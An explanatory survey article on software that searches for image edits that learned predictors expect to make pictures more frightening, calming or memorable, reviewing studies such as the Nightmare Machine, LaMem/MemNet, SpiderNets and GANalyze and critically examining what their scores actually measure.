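# Optimising Images for Emotional Impact with Learned Predictors of Viewer Reaction

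## What it means to optimise an image for a viewer's reaction

Optimising an image for emotional impact means using software to search for the version that a model predicts will produce the strongest reaction in viewers, or a particular reaction chosen in advance. The model is trained on people's recorded responses to many pictures. Given a new picture, it returns a number that estimates, for example, how much fear or pleasure viewers will feel, or how likely they are to remember the picture. Researchers have built such systems to make social media feeds calmer, to study what makes a picture memorable, and to identify which repairs would make a street look safer.

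A model estimates how afraid people will be when they look at a photograph of an ordinary street at dusk. The estimate is 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. An editing program darkens a doorway, which raises the estimate to 4.6, so the program keeps the change. It then adds a parked van, but the estimate falls to 4.5, so it removes the van. Adding a broken streetlamp raises the estimate to 5.2, so the streetlamp is kept. After a few hundred rounds, the estimate reaches 8 without anyone having looked at the edited image.

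### The loop and its parts

The *predictor* is the model that takes an image and outputs the reaction expected from viewers. (Papers also call it an assessor, a scorer or a regressor.) An *editor* alters an existing picture, while a *generator* makes a new one. A *search rule* determines which change to try next and which to keep, and a *limit* sets how far the picture may depart from the original. The editor produces a candidate picture, the predictor scores it, and the search rule uses the score to choose the editor's next change. The *viewer* is not part of this loop unless somebody collects the viewer's reactions and uses them to retrain the predictor or steer the search.

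The search rule can be as simple as the one in the street example, which tries a change and keeps it if the score goes up. A faster kind of rule is possible because many predictors are neural networks, whose output changes smoothly when the input changes slightly. Software can calculate the direction in which to adjust all the picture's settings at once so that the score improves fastest (this direction comes from the *gradient*), take a small step that way, and calculate again.

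Why have a limit at all? Because the surest way to make a street photograph frightening might be to replace it with a photograph of something else. Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025), in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, built three editors meant to make social media pictures less stirring, and they wrote the limit into the goal itself. In the simplest of the three, the software looks for the brightness, contrast and colour settings that minimise

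w₁ · D(original, edited) + w₂ · ‖target emotion − predicted emotion‖²

Here D measures how much the edited picture's content differs from the original's. The two weights set a trade-off in which a larger w₂ produces more emotional change but a less faithful picture.

Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, did something similar to the street example, but to make streets seem safer. They looked for small changes that would reduce how unsafe from crime each of 50 scenes from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore seemed. A vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, proposed up to five changes per scene, such as removing the graffiti from a particular wall. An image editor had up to five attempts at each change. Another vision-language model enforced the limit by rejecting any result that no longer showed the same place,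 altered other parts of the scene, or looked unreal or implausible. Of 250 proposals, 177 passed.

A predictor then scored the remaining images for safety from 0 to 10. It had learned from Place Pulse, which crowdsourced comparisons between pairs of Google Street View images (*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, 2026). The edits raised predicted safety by 0.37 points on average, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 3.8. Repainting crosswalks raised it by 0.77 on average and adding greenery by 0.65. Repairing street lighting, which urban-design theory links to a feeling of safety, lowered it by 0.23, though there were only eight such edits. Tang and Law suspect that the predictor may have learned little more than to rate greener streets as safer. They have not yet shown the edited streets to people, so these figures are only the predictor's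 estimates.

Tang and Law also test each change separately against the original image, without adding one change on top of another. A program that did combine changes, and kept those that *lowered* the safety score, would come close to the imaginary example of the street at dusk and would need hardly any new parts.

### The terms

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its *valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its *arousal*, which is how intense or activating it is. A photograph of a still lake might produce high valence and low arousal, while a winning goal might produce high levels of both. A snarling dog might produce low valence and high arousal, and a wilted wreath on a grave low levels of both. Gebhardt and colleagues put valence and arousal on scales from 0 to 1 and aim for a valence of 0.5 and an arousal of 0, meaning a picture that leaves people neither pleased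 nor displeased, and not at all stirred.

A terrifying picture and an infuriating one can have nearly the same two coordinates, which is a problem for anyone interested in fear. Some predictors therefore sort pictures into named emotions. Zhan, Gu and Fang (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing*, use eight: amusement, anger, awe, contentment, disgust, excitement, fear and sadness.

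*Memorability* is the probability that viewers recognise an image when they see it again, measured across many people. It is not an emotion, so if 80 out of 100 viewers recognise a picture on its second showing, its memorability is roughly 0.8 whatever they felt about it.

A *generator* is a model that produces images from random numbers, a text prompt or an existing picture. In *Nightmare Machine*, Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues (2021) describe an older type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures, another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. After training on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, their GAN could turn a list of random numbers into a plausible face of 64 by 64 pixels.

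The space of all such lists is the generator's *latent space*, and nearby points in it give similar pictures. Changing the numbers slightly might turn the face a little or make it start to smile. This makes the latent space convenient to search, because a program can move through it in small steps while the predictor scores each picture. The GANalyze experiments of 2019 used this method.

A *diffusion model* is a newer kind of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. If asked for an empty street at night, it might settle the large areas of light and dark early on and the window frames near the end. The most powerful editor that Gebhardt and colleagues built first works backwards from a photograph to the noise that would have produced it. It then removes the noise again, using a predictor's gradient at every step to push the result towards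 the target emotion, a technique called *guidance*. Because the picture partly forms anew, its content can change as well as its colours. In their edits, faces took on different expressions, clothing covered more skin, and people looked older.

### Depicted, felt and done

A picture of a weeping woman depicts grief, but it may not cause grief in the viewer, and a viewer who feels grief may donate or scroll on. Papers in this field often don't distinguish between depicting an emotion and causing it. Zhan and colleagues, for example, describe the aim of emotional image editing as changing the affect that an image "conveys or evokes", as though the two were the same.

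Yet their own paper illustrates the gap well by citing a 2002 study in which Ochsner and colleagues used the example of women crying outside a church. The same image is sad to a viewer who thinks the scene is a funeral and joyful to one who thinks it is a wedding. In that study, people who reinterpreted photographs in this way reported fewer negative feelings about them. A predictor that receives only the pixels has no information about how a particular viewer interprets the scene, so at best it estimates how people react on average.

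Even asking viewers directly leaves some room for error, because they may be judging a picture's genre instead of reporting a feeling. Yanardag and colleagues point out that a person who votes a picture "scary" may be frightened, or may only be noting that it resembles what frightening pictures usually look like.

Gebhardt and colleagues got different results when they tested their image editors with a predictor, with human ratings and in a social media feed. All three editors moved the predictor's scores in the intended direction, but when 56 people rated the pictures, only the diffusion editor both lowered arousal and brought valence to neutral. The team then put that editor's pictures into a social media feed. The total time people spent there did not differ from the time they spent with the unedited pictures, although an exploratory analysis found that, among people who left the feed,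 those who saw the edited pictures left earlier.

The score is a model's prediction of how viewers will react, and it is easily mistaken for a measurement of their reactions. Zhan and colleagues report that their editor reached the requested emotion in 91.75% of 400 cases, but a predictor judged the results, and the team selected the cases after the fact. The figure is good evidence that an editing network can produce images that a predictor network matches to the requested emotion.

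### How this differs from a photographer's craft

People have tried to move each other with pictures for as long as there have been pictures. A competent photographer knows that long shadows make an alley menacing, and an advertiser can show two drafts to a test audience and run the one that does better.

A predictor, however, estimates the reaction as a number before anyone has seen the image. It can compare ten thousand drafts overnight, without the fatigue or expense of a test audience, so software can take over the search. The software doesn't need to be programmed with the photographer's knowledge about shadows. It will find whatever raises the score, whether that is shadows or a meaningless tint.

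Finding the best settings for an image has also become much faster. *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* (Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt, 2026) replaces the slow search with a small network that predicts the settings in one pass. On the same graphics processor, this cut the time per image from about 80 seconds to 3.7 milliseconds. The network takes 46 milliseconds on a phone, but the paper's app needs a new prediction only once every 60 frames and reuses the old settings in between, so it can alter Instagram video live, at 60 frames a second, on a Samsung Galaxy S23.

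So far, this kind of optimisation has had only a small effect on people's reactions. Among 54 participants, the mildest setting lowered the average arousal rating from 4.55 to 4.36, which was not significantly different from the effect of turning the pictures grey. The editor can only change properties of the whole frame, such as exposure, saturation and contrast, so it could darken the street at dusk but could not put a figure in the doorway. Tailoring the edit to each picture also adds little. When Rochi and colleagues averaged the settings into one fixed filter for all pictures, the shift in predicted arousal was only about 15% weaker.

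Rochi and colleagues trained their network on requests to raise arousal as well as to lower it, so the app could request more arousal just by using a positive number instead of a negative one. They warn that somebody could do this without the user's knowledge to increase engagement, such as viewing time, clicks and shares. Their study tested only reductions on people, so it is unknown how well the network can raise a viewer's arousal.

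Finally, the search can run again for each audience or each person. Unlike a poster, a picture on a phone can differ from viewer to viewer. Given one predictor for teenagers and another for pensioners, the same photograph could reach the two groups in different versions, with neither group aware of the other's. Some researchers have evolved frightening images from a single viewer's responses.

### The Nightmare Machine

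Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan made the first widely seen attempt to make AI frighten people, in an MIT Media Lab project at Halloween 2016. The project was partly a joke. Rahwan explained in MIT News' *Scene at MIT* that people already feared AI in the abstract, so the team wanted to see whether an AI could scare them "in an immediate, visceral sense".

The team used *style transfer*, in which a neural network combines the content of one picture with the texture and colouring of another. For "Haunted Places", the team applied the look of a haunted house to a photograph of the Media Lab. It also altered pictures of famous landmarks this way, drawing further styles from ghost towns and what Cebrian, in SiliconANGLE (2016), called "toxic cities". For "Haunted Faces", there was no large collection of scary faces to learn from, so the team generated ordinary faces with its celebrity-trained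 GAN and applied the style of a single frightening image to them.

Visitors to the website then voted on whether each picture was scary, and the reported totals vary by date. On 31 October 2016, SiliconANGLE reported more than 200,000 votes and MIT News reported more than 300,000. By early November, the team was telling the student newspaper The Tech that it had over 800,000 (*New Media Lab algorithm brings Halloween scares to the world of AI*). The 2021 paper reports 1,091,345 votes over nine months, all on a pool of 500 faces. Analytics India Magazine's *MIT Creates A Psychopathic AI Named Norman, Because Why Not* later gave a figure of more than two million, which may include votes on the landmarks.

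Visitors' votes probably ranked the Nightmare Machine's images but never changed the generator. According to the 2021 paper, the generator learned from celebrity photographs, its style came from one image, and the pool of faces stayed fixed while people voted. Visitors got a page of freshly generated images after every ten votes, but the paper mentions no step by which their votes shaped those images, and it lists tailoring images to particular users as future work. Press accounts from 2016 give a different impression. SiliconANGLE reported that the AI learned from the votes to create its own disturbing images. Live Science's *A.I. 'Nightmare Machine' Knows What Scares You* cites the website's instructions, which said voting would help the algorithm "learn scariness", and Rahwan spoke there of refinement through crowd feedback. The paper's account is more likely to be right because it is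 more detailed and comes from the people who built the system.

Yanardag and colleagues later used the votes to train a weak predictor. They took the 200 faces with the most "scary" votes and the 200 with the most "not scary" votes, and trained a network to tell them apart. It was right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also tried to predict individual taste from the votes of 10,000 visitors, counting "scary" as +1 and "not scary" as −1. The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.93. Predicting zero every time would give an error of exactly 1, so this result offers little support for their suggestion that the method could tailor frightening images to specific users. The Nightmare Machine thus had a generator, viewers and eventually a predictor, but it did not use the predictor to search for scarier images. A Hacker News commenter quoted in The Tech imagined that step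 straight away: "Gradient descent on stimuli to get what you want out of adversaries."

The team tested whether the faces frightened people. They randomly assigned 752 participants to see the ten faces with the most "scary" votes, the ten with the fewest, or ten neutral faces from a standard research collection, then gave them established questionnaires on mood and anxiety. Both sets of generated faces raised anxiety clearly above the level for the neutral faces, by 0.58 of a standard deviation for the "scary" set and 0.48 for the "less scary" one. The two sets did not differ significantly, even though they came from opposite ends of a ranking based on more than a million votes. Perhaps most of the anxiety came from the distorted, half-decayed look that style transfer gave every generated face.

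## How models learn to predict viewers' reactions

Yanardag and colleagues built their weak predictor of scary faces in much the same way as others in the field. Researchers choose a set of pictures, collect many people's responses to each, and average them into one score per picture. They then train a network to predict that score from the pixels alone, and test it on pictures left out of training.

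Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its outputs land as close as possible to the human averages. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error,

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of pictures, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for picture i, and yᵢ is the viewers' average response to it. Human responses are expensive, and a few thousand pictures are too few to teach a blank network to see. Researchers therefore usually start with a network that already recognises objects. They remove its last layer, which outputs labels such as "tabby cat", and put in one that outputs a single number.

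Researchers often test only whether a predictor ranks the test pictures in the same order as viewers do. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Most of the correlations below are Spearman correlations.

### The memory game

Memorability is the easiest of these reactions to measure, because viewers only have to recognise a picture, not describe a feeling. For *What makes an image memorable?* (2011), Isola, Xiao and colleagues paid 665 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play a memory game. Each picture appeared for one second, with a 1.4-second gap before the next, and players pressed the space bar whenever they saw a repeat.

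The stream contained 2,222 pictures that the team wanted to score, and each was repeated once, after 91 to 109 others. Another 8,220 pictures served as fillers. Some fillers were repeated after only one to seven pictures, which any attentive player should notice. The game ended for players who missed more than half of the last ten of these easy repeats.

A picture's memorability score was the percentage of players who recognised it when it appeared again. About 78 players contributed to each score, and the average score was 67.5%. Players pressed the bar by mistake for about 11% of new pictures, so lucky presses can explain only a small part of the scores.

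Different people tend to remember the same pictures. The team split the players at random into two halves and scored every picture separately in each half. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.75. One half recognised its hundred best-remembered pictures 93% of the time, and the other half recognised them 85% of the time. The drop is what one would expect if some of the hundred ranked that high by luck.

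This agreement also limits how well a predictor can do, though the limit can be higher than the 0.75 that researchers usually treat as a ceiling. A network that reproduced the first half's scores perfectly would match the second half's at only 0.75, because each half's scores are a noisy estimate of what people in general would remember. A predictor that had found the underlying average would be affected by the noise in only one half. Under the standard assumptions of test theory, its limit is the square root of the agreement, or about 0.87 here. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images*, likewise advise treating agreement between groups as a measure of how reliable the data are, not as the most a model could achieve.

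Asking people which pictures they expect to remember is simpler than testing their memory, but their answers are inaccurate. For *Understanding the intrinsic memorability of images*, Isola, Parikh and colleagues (2011) had ten people guess the memorability of each of the 2,222 pictures and compared the guesses with the game's results. *Is Image Memorability Prediction Solved?* (Perera, Tal and Zelnik-Manor, 2019) reviews such work and reports that guesses match memory poorly because people wrongly expect beautiful and interesting pictures to be memorable.

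The first predictors did much better than chance. Isola, Xiao and their co-authors reached 0.46 on new pictures using general visual features such as edges and textures. Counting the objects in a picture gave only 0.05, but knowing which objects it contained and what kind of scene it showed gave 0.50. People, interiors and human-sized objects raised the predicted score, while wide views and natural scenery lowered it.

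### MemNet and its successors

Progress then depended on more data. Khosla, Raju and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding and Predicting Image Memorability at a Large Scale*, built LaMem, a collection of 60,000 pictures with about 80 responses each. They made the game faster by showing each picture for 0.6 seconds and letting repeats return after anything from 35 to 150 others. People recognise less after a longer delay, so the team corrected every score to a common delay T with

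m(t) = m(T) + α log(t/T)

where m(t) is the picture's memorability after delay t and α is a rate of forgetting that all pictures share.

MemNet is a network that already recognised objects and scenes and was then retrained on LaMem. It scored 0.64 on new pictures, compared with an agreement of 0.68 between groups of people, and its developers described this as near-human. The comparison may slightly overstate MemNet's performance, because the 0.64 applies to scores corrected for mistaken presses, while the 0.68 seems to come from correct detections alone. On uncorrected scores, MemNet reached only 0.57.

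Khosla and colleagues also ran an experiment that few makers of predictors attempt, turning each of 250 photographs into three cartoon versions. One kept the detail in the regions that MemNet rated as memorable and removed it elsewhere, one did the opposite, and one fell in between. New players recognised the first version most often and the opposite version least often, which is good evidence that MemNet had picked out parts of a picture that memory depends on. However, all the cartoons tended to be less memorable than the original photographs.

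By 2019, Perera and colleagues had reached 0.67 on LaMem, nearly the level of human agreement. They concluded that the benchmark had little room left to show improvement. They also questioned whether it had enough viewers per picture and whether it should have recorded how much those viewers differed.

Zalcher, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) have since passed the supposed ceiling, reaching 0.741 in *Don't Judge Before You CLIP*. Their predictor is based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They suggest that captions written by people partly reflect how people feel about pictures, so CLIP may already have learned something about those feelings. They got their best result by adding a small set of adjustable weights to CLIP's image network. Leaving the network unchanged and training only a new output stage gave 0.691, while retraining the whole network gave 0.618. They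 think full retraining erased much of what CLIP had already learned.

The network's score of 0.741 is below the limit for LaMem, which would be about 0.82 by the square-root rule, so it doesn't show that the network predicts memorability better than people do. The network scored only 0.45 on THINGS, a separate collection of 26,107 photographs of objects. Some of that drop may be due to the test data, because Zhao and colleagues found that two halves of the THINGS viewers agreed at only 0.19.

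Much of what these networks pick up is the kind of thing a picture shows. In *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders*, Takmaz, Gatt and Dotlačil (2025) report that in MemCat, a collection of 10,000 pictures in five categories, landscapes have an average memorability of 0.53 and food has 0.80. Pictures whose parts resemble one another, like an expanse of sky, tend to be forgettable.

Takmaz and colleagues also trained a small network, without giving it any memorability scores, to compress CLIP's description of each picture and then reconstruct it. Pictures with worse reconstructions tended to be more memorable, with a correlation of up to 0.57. People seem to remember pictures that are hard to summarise in terms of other pictures.

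Category is of little use for making a photograph more memorable when its subject must stay the same. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) removed the effect of category by showing players streams of images from a single class, such as teapots. In all ten classes tested, players were more likely to remember the images that looked least typical of their class.

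A LaMem-trained predictor matched these within-class scores at only 0.26, while Jing and colleagues' own predictor reached 0.64, compared with human agreement of 0.69. Their scores were calculated differently from LaMem's, which would lower the LaMem-trained predictor's match somewhat. For one teapot with a face-like texture, the LaMem-trained predictor focused on the spout and handle, while theirs focused on the face.

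### Ratings of emotion

Researchers mostly measure emotional reactions by showing people a picture and asking how it makes them feel. Viewers might rate its valence and arousal on scales, or choose an emotion from a list. Psychologists have published several sets of pictures with average ratings. The best known is the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), and others are the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) and the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS). Psychologists used these sets in the laboratory long before anyone trained a network on them. *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli* explains that such sets help psychologists induce emotional states in experiments.

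Networks predict viewers' average ratings well. *SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results and gives correlations of about 0.88 for valence and 0.85 for arousal on IAPS. Predictors that use only overall properties such as colour and texture explain about 20% of the variation in valence, so most of the information is in what the picture shows.

Predicting which emotion a picture evokes is harder than predicting whether the reaction is positive or negative. Zalcher and colleagues tested their CLIP-based predictor on EmoSet, which has 118,102 pictures labelled with the same eight emotions that Zhan and colleagues use for editing. The predictor distinguished positive from negative in 98% of cases and identified the correct emotion in 85%. Most of its errors were therefore probably between two positive emotions or two negative ones, such as fear and anger.

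In 2019, to test whether a network that predicts emotions has anything in common with a brain, Philip Kragel and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, to sort pictures into 20 emotion categories. Neuroscience News' *A computer that understands how you feel* reports that the resulting network, EmoNet, was reliable for 11 of them when the team tested it on 25,000 images. (The valence predictor built for the GANalyze experiments is a different network with the same name.) Kragel's EmoNet identified pictures of craving or sexual desire with more than 95% accuracy but was less accurate for awe, confusion and surprise. Some of its outputs seem to reflect shortcuts. A black screen produced "anxiety", plain red produced "craving", and showing two puppies instead of one changed the output from "amusement" to "romance".

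The team then scanned the brains of 18 people while they looked at 112 images for four seconds each. Activity in the occipital lobe, the area at the back of the brain where visual processing begins, matched the activity of EmoNet's emotion units. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, this region distinguished the emotion categories better than other parts of the cortex did.

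Kragel concluded that EmoNet represents emotions in a biologically plausible way. But a match in the *visual* cortex could also arise because the network and the brain both register what is in the picture, and a snarling dog looks different from a puppy. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* makes this explanation more plausible. Using IAPS and NAPS pictures, it reports units that respond selectively to emotional pictures in a network trained only to recognise objects, but not in an untrained copy. The brain scans are therefore better evidence that pictures contain visible cues to emotion than that EmoNet models the feeling itself.

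### Fear of spiders

Pegler and colleagues offer the clearest example of a predictor for fear. They want to automate part of exposure therapy, in which a patient faces something they fear at gradually increasing intensity, and this requires knowing in advance how frightening each picture is. Adults who were afraid of spiders rated pictures from 0 (no fear) to 100 (extreme fear). After exclusions, the data covered 148 raters and 313 pictures, mostly of spiders and some of cobwebs alone, with about 43 ratings each.

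In an unusually strict test, the team divided the raters into two groups of 74, trained networks on one group's average scores, and tested them on the other group's averages for pictures not used in training. The best single network was off by 9.78 points on average. Since the pictures' average scores cluster around 50, always predicting 50 would be off by roughly 15 points, so the network's error is about a third smaller.

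The raters' average scores were so stable that a perfect predictor could explain about 97% of the variation between pictures. The best single network explained 61%, so unreliable ratings are not what limits the predictions. More pictures of the same kind might not help much, because the best type of network had made nearly all its gains by about 255 pictures. Many of the worst errors came from unusual cases, such as a golden spider worn as jewellery.

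The errors were also larger for the least and most frightening pictures, which were rare in the training data. A therapist choosing the next picture in a series can tolerate these errors, but software that searches for the most frightening picture will favour pictures for which the predictor is least reliable. When the team generated images to maximise one network's score, the predictions averaged 157 on a scale that ends at 100.

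### Asking a general-purpose model

One alternative to training a special predictor is to ask multimodal models, such as the vision-language models that Tang and Law used, for a score. In *From Pixels to Feelings*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 13 of these models to rate 120 pictures for each of several properties and compared the answers with reference scores. The results for valence and memorability differed greatly.

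| Model | Valence | Memorability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Specialist predictor | 0.59 | 0.50 |

*Rank correlation with human scores, from Chen and colleagues*

An off-the-shelf general model predicted valence about as well as a specialist model, or better, though Chen and colleagues trained the specialist on only 800 pictures. Anyone with access to such a general model has a usable predictor of whether a picture will please people, without having to collect ratings.

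For memorability, the correlations are too close to zero to distinguish from chance with 120 pictures. Further training on 800 examples changed little, raising one model's correlation from 0.04 to 0.17 and lowering those of two others. This may be because people write a lot about how pictures make them feel but almost nothing about which ones they would recognise two minutes later, and they are poor at guessing which ones they would. The CLIP-based predictor shows that memorability can be predicted from the picture, but these models did not do so when asked. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, so these results for 2025 models may not hold today.

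### What an average score hides

Suppose two equally large groups of viewers rate the emotional impact of an image. Everyone in the first group rates it 0.1, and everyone in the second rates it 0.9. A network trained on squared error will learn to output the average, 0.5, because that value of m minimises (m − 0.1)² + (m − 0.9)², even though no viewer gave a rating near 0.5. An image that everyone rates 0.5 gets the same score, so the output doesn't show whether viewers agreed.

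If an editor changes the first image so that the groups' ratings become 0.3 and 0.8, the average rises to 0.55. A search rule would keep this change, even though the people most moved by the original now feel less. The average also depends on group size. If nine in ten raters had come from the first group, the original average would have been 0.18, and the predictor would rate the image as harmless to everyone.

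SpiderNets gives an idea of how much viewers differ. Its network was off by 9.78 points when predicting group averages but by 25.76 when predicting individual ratings, even though all the raters feared spiders. The error would presumably be larger for someone who likes spiders.

Memory varies between people too, even though they tend to remember the same pictures. Zhao and colleagues modelled individual decisions in the memory game. Their model stores each picture as a point with some blur around it, lets the points drift over time to represent forgetting, and outputs "seen" if a new picture lies close enough to any of them. The drift rate and the standard for "close enough" vary from person to person. Differences in drift rate explained 59% of the variation in how well people performed, and differences in the standard explained 13%.

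The same model shows why context affects memorability. People who had recently seen a similar picture were more likely to believe, wrongly, that they had seen the new one. A lighthouse is easier to recognise among portraits than among forty other lighthouses. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat memorability as an average over viewers and what they saw beforehand, rather than as a fixed property of the image.

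Isola, Xiao and their co-authors acknowledged that people remember photographs of friends and family events, but deliberately studied pictures without such personal associations. A predictor trained on strangers' responses cannot account for these associations, such as when a man in the picture is the viewer's late father.

The predictors leave out cultural differences mostly by accident. Isola, Khosla and Jing and their teams all recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, and a predictor learns the reactions of whoever signed up. Collecting ratings in more places would help only if the predictor also received information about the viewer. Otherwise the new ratings are just averaged with the rest, as in the example of 0.1 and 0.9.

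Finally, a rating is a self-report made under particular conditions. Each person in the spider study rated 95 pictures, one after another, with no spider in the room. A fear score of 80 collected this way is useful for ranking pictures, but it doesn't show whether the person's heart was racing or whether they would have looked away from the same picture at home.

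## Raising a score inside an image generator: the GANalyze experiments

The GANalyze experiments of 2019 used a memorability predictor to guide changes to generated pictures, then used the memory game to test the edited pictures on people.

### Earlier attempts with faces and filters

Khosla, Bainbridge and colleagues (2013), in *Modifying the Memorability of Face Photographs*, wanted to make a portrait more or less memorable while keeping the person recognisable. They described each face with a list of numbers, x, for its shape and colouring. Their software then looked for the list that minimises

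C_id(x) + λ · C_mem(x) + γ · C_attr(x)

The first term grows as the face looks less like the original person. The second grows as the predicted memorability moves away from the requested value, and the third grows as traits such as age, attractiveness or emotion change. The team set λ to 10 and γ to 1, which gave memorability the most weight.

The predictor relied on hand-designed image features whose values can jump when a face changes slightly, so following a gradient was unlikely to work. The software instead tried random changes at a fixed distance from the original face, kept the best one, and repeated this at half the distance.

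The team made two versions of each of 505 faces, aiming to raise the memorability score by 0.2 in one and lower it by 0.2 in the other. Separate groups of people played the memory game with the two versions. Players remembered the "higher" version better than the "lower" one in about 74% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure fell to 60% when the software could change only the shape of the face. These figures compare the edited versions with each other, so they don't show how often players remembered the "higher" version better than the original photograph.

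Siarohin, Zen and colleagues (2017), in *How to Make an Image More Memorable?*, moved from faces to photographs of any kind. They used style transfer, the technique behind the Nightmare Machine, with 100 abstract paintings as the styles. A network estimated how much each painting's style would raise or lower a photograph's memorability, so the software could apply only the most promising styles.

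The team tested the results with a second predictor rather than with people. They trained two predictors on separate halves of LaMem's training pictures, used one to guide the edits, and used the other to score them "as a proxy for human assessment". This is better than using the same predictor for both, but the two had the same design and learned from the same kind of data, so they may make the same mistakes.

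Matching the painting to the photograph also added little. The network correctly predicted whether a painting would raise or lower the second predictor's score in 72% of cases. Predictions based only on each painting's average effect, ignoring the photograph, were correct in 68%.

### One direction for every picture

Nobody can say exactly what makes one picture of a dog more memorable than another, so in *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) wanted to see what changes as a picture becomes more memorable. They searched once for a single direction in a generator's latent space that would raise the predicted score from any starting point, instead of running a new search for every picture.

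Their generator was BigGAN, a GAN that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "cheeseburger" and "flamingo". It takes a list of random numbers, z, and a class label, y. The predictor was MemNet, the network trained on LaMem. The team looked for the direction θ that minimises

L(θ) = E[ ( A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α) )² ]

Here G(z, y) is the original picture and A gives its predicted memorability. The direction θ is a list of numbers as long as z, and training changes only θ. α is the requested change in the score, and it also sets how far to move along θ. A negative α means the edit should make the picture less memorable. E is the average over random choices of z, y and α. The loss is zero if every edit changes the score by exactly the requested amount.

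Suppose a training step starts with a random z, the class "cheeseburger" and an α of 0.2. BigGAN generates an image of a cheeseburger and MemNet scores it at 0.60, so the target is 0.80. The software adds 0.2θ to z and generates a second image, which scores 0.65. The error is −0.15, and its square is 0.0225.

The software now works backwards through MemNet and BigGAN, leaving both unchanged, to find how each number in θ affected the error. The gradient of the squared error is

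2 × (−0.15) × 0.2 × ∇A = −0.06 ∇A

where ∇A is the direction in latent space that raises the second cheeseburger's score fastest. Training moves θ a little against this gradient, which means towards ∇A. If α had been −0.2 and the score had fallen too little, the error and α would both have the opposite sign, and θ would again move towards ∇A.

Each step averages over four such examples, and the team drew 400,000 random starting points. The best change for a cheeseburger may work poorly for a flamingo, so θ is a compromise that works reasonably well across classes.

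After training, an edit takes one addition and one run of the generator, without MemNet, and adjusting α changes the strength of the edit. On new pictures, the predicted score rose by 0.68 per unit of α, so setting α to 0.2 to request a rise of 0.2 produced a rise of about 0.14 on average.

Unlike the cost function for faces, this loss has no term that keeps the edited picture close to the original. The fixed class label partly compensates, since without it a search might replace a lighthouse with a more memorable face. But the loss does not preserve the rest of the scene, so an edit can enlarge a dog until it fills most of the picture.

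### Did people remember the edited pictures?

The team tested 1,500 sets of five pictures, two sets from each of 750 classes. Each set contained an original and four edits, with α at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Workers on Mechanical Turk played the memory game, seeing each picture for 600 milliseconds with an 800-millisecond gap before the next. Each series had 215 pictures, of which 60 were test pictures that reappeared after 34 to 139 others. No player saw more than one version of the same picture, so players could not mistake an edited picture for its original.

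About three people saw each picture, which is far too few to score pictures individually. But the test produced 4,740 responses at each value of α, enough to estimate the average effect well.

The *hit rate*, the share of repeats that players recognised, rose with every step of α. The *log odds* of a hit, the natural logarithm of the ratio of hits to misses, rose by an estimated 1.92 per unit of α (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.12).

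For example, a picture with a hit rate of 60% has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and log odds of 0.41. Raising α by 0.2 adds 1.92 × 0.2 = 0.38 to the log odds, for a total of 0.79, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 69%. Lowering α by 0.2 reduces the hit rate to about 51%.

The paper mistakenly describes this result as an increase of 0.19 in log odds for each 0.01 of α, but the coefficient implies 0.19 for each 0.1. If the printed figure were correct, the same edit would have raised the hit rate from 60% to more than 98%.

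An improvement of nine percentage points is substantial for an edit that leaves the subject the same, but it is smaller than MemNet predicted. In this example, the edit raised the predicted score by about 0.14 and the hit rate by about 0.09, roughly two-thirds as much.

To test whether people remembered the edited pictures because the edits made them look odd, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed workers a generated picture next to a real photograph of the same class for 1.6 seconds and asked which was generated. The workers' accuracy did not change significantly with α. The confidence interval is consistent with a difference of at most about three percentage points between the least and most memorable versions, so the edits did not make the images noticeably easier to spot as fake.

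The GANalyze analysis counts only hits and misses, so it is less clear whether people remembered the edited pictures better or were just more inclined to press the key. When Khosla and colleagues scored faces in 2013, they subtracted false alarms from hits because some faces seem familiar even to people who have never seen them.

A later experiment suggests that this could matter. *Generating Memorable Images Based on Human Visual Memory Schemas* (Kyle-Davidson, Bors and Evans, 2020) trained a generator to produce memorable or forgettable scenes from scratch, guided by maps of the regions that people remember, and evaluated the scenes with a separate predictor. *Modulating human memory for complex scenes with artificially generated images* (2022) improved the generator and tested its kitchen scenes on people.

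Viewers recognised 45% of the "memorable" scenes when they were repeated and 39% of the others. They also mistook 20% of the memorable scenes for repeats on first viewing, compared with 16% of the others. Subtracting these false alarms reduces the memorable scenes' advantage from six percentage points to two. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. Still, Goetschalckx and colleagues describe their most memorable cheeseburger as "more canonical" than the original, and a very typical cheeseburger could easily seem familiar even to someone who hadn't seen it before.

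### What changed in the pictures

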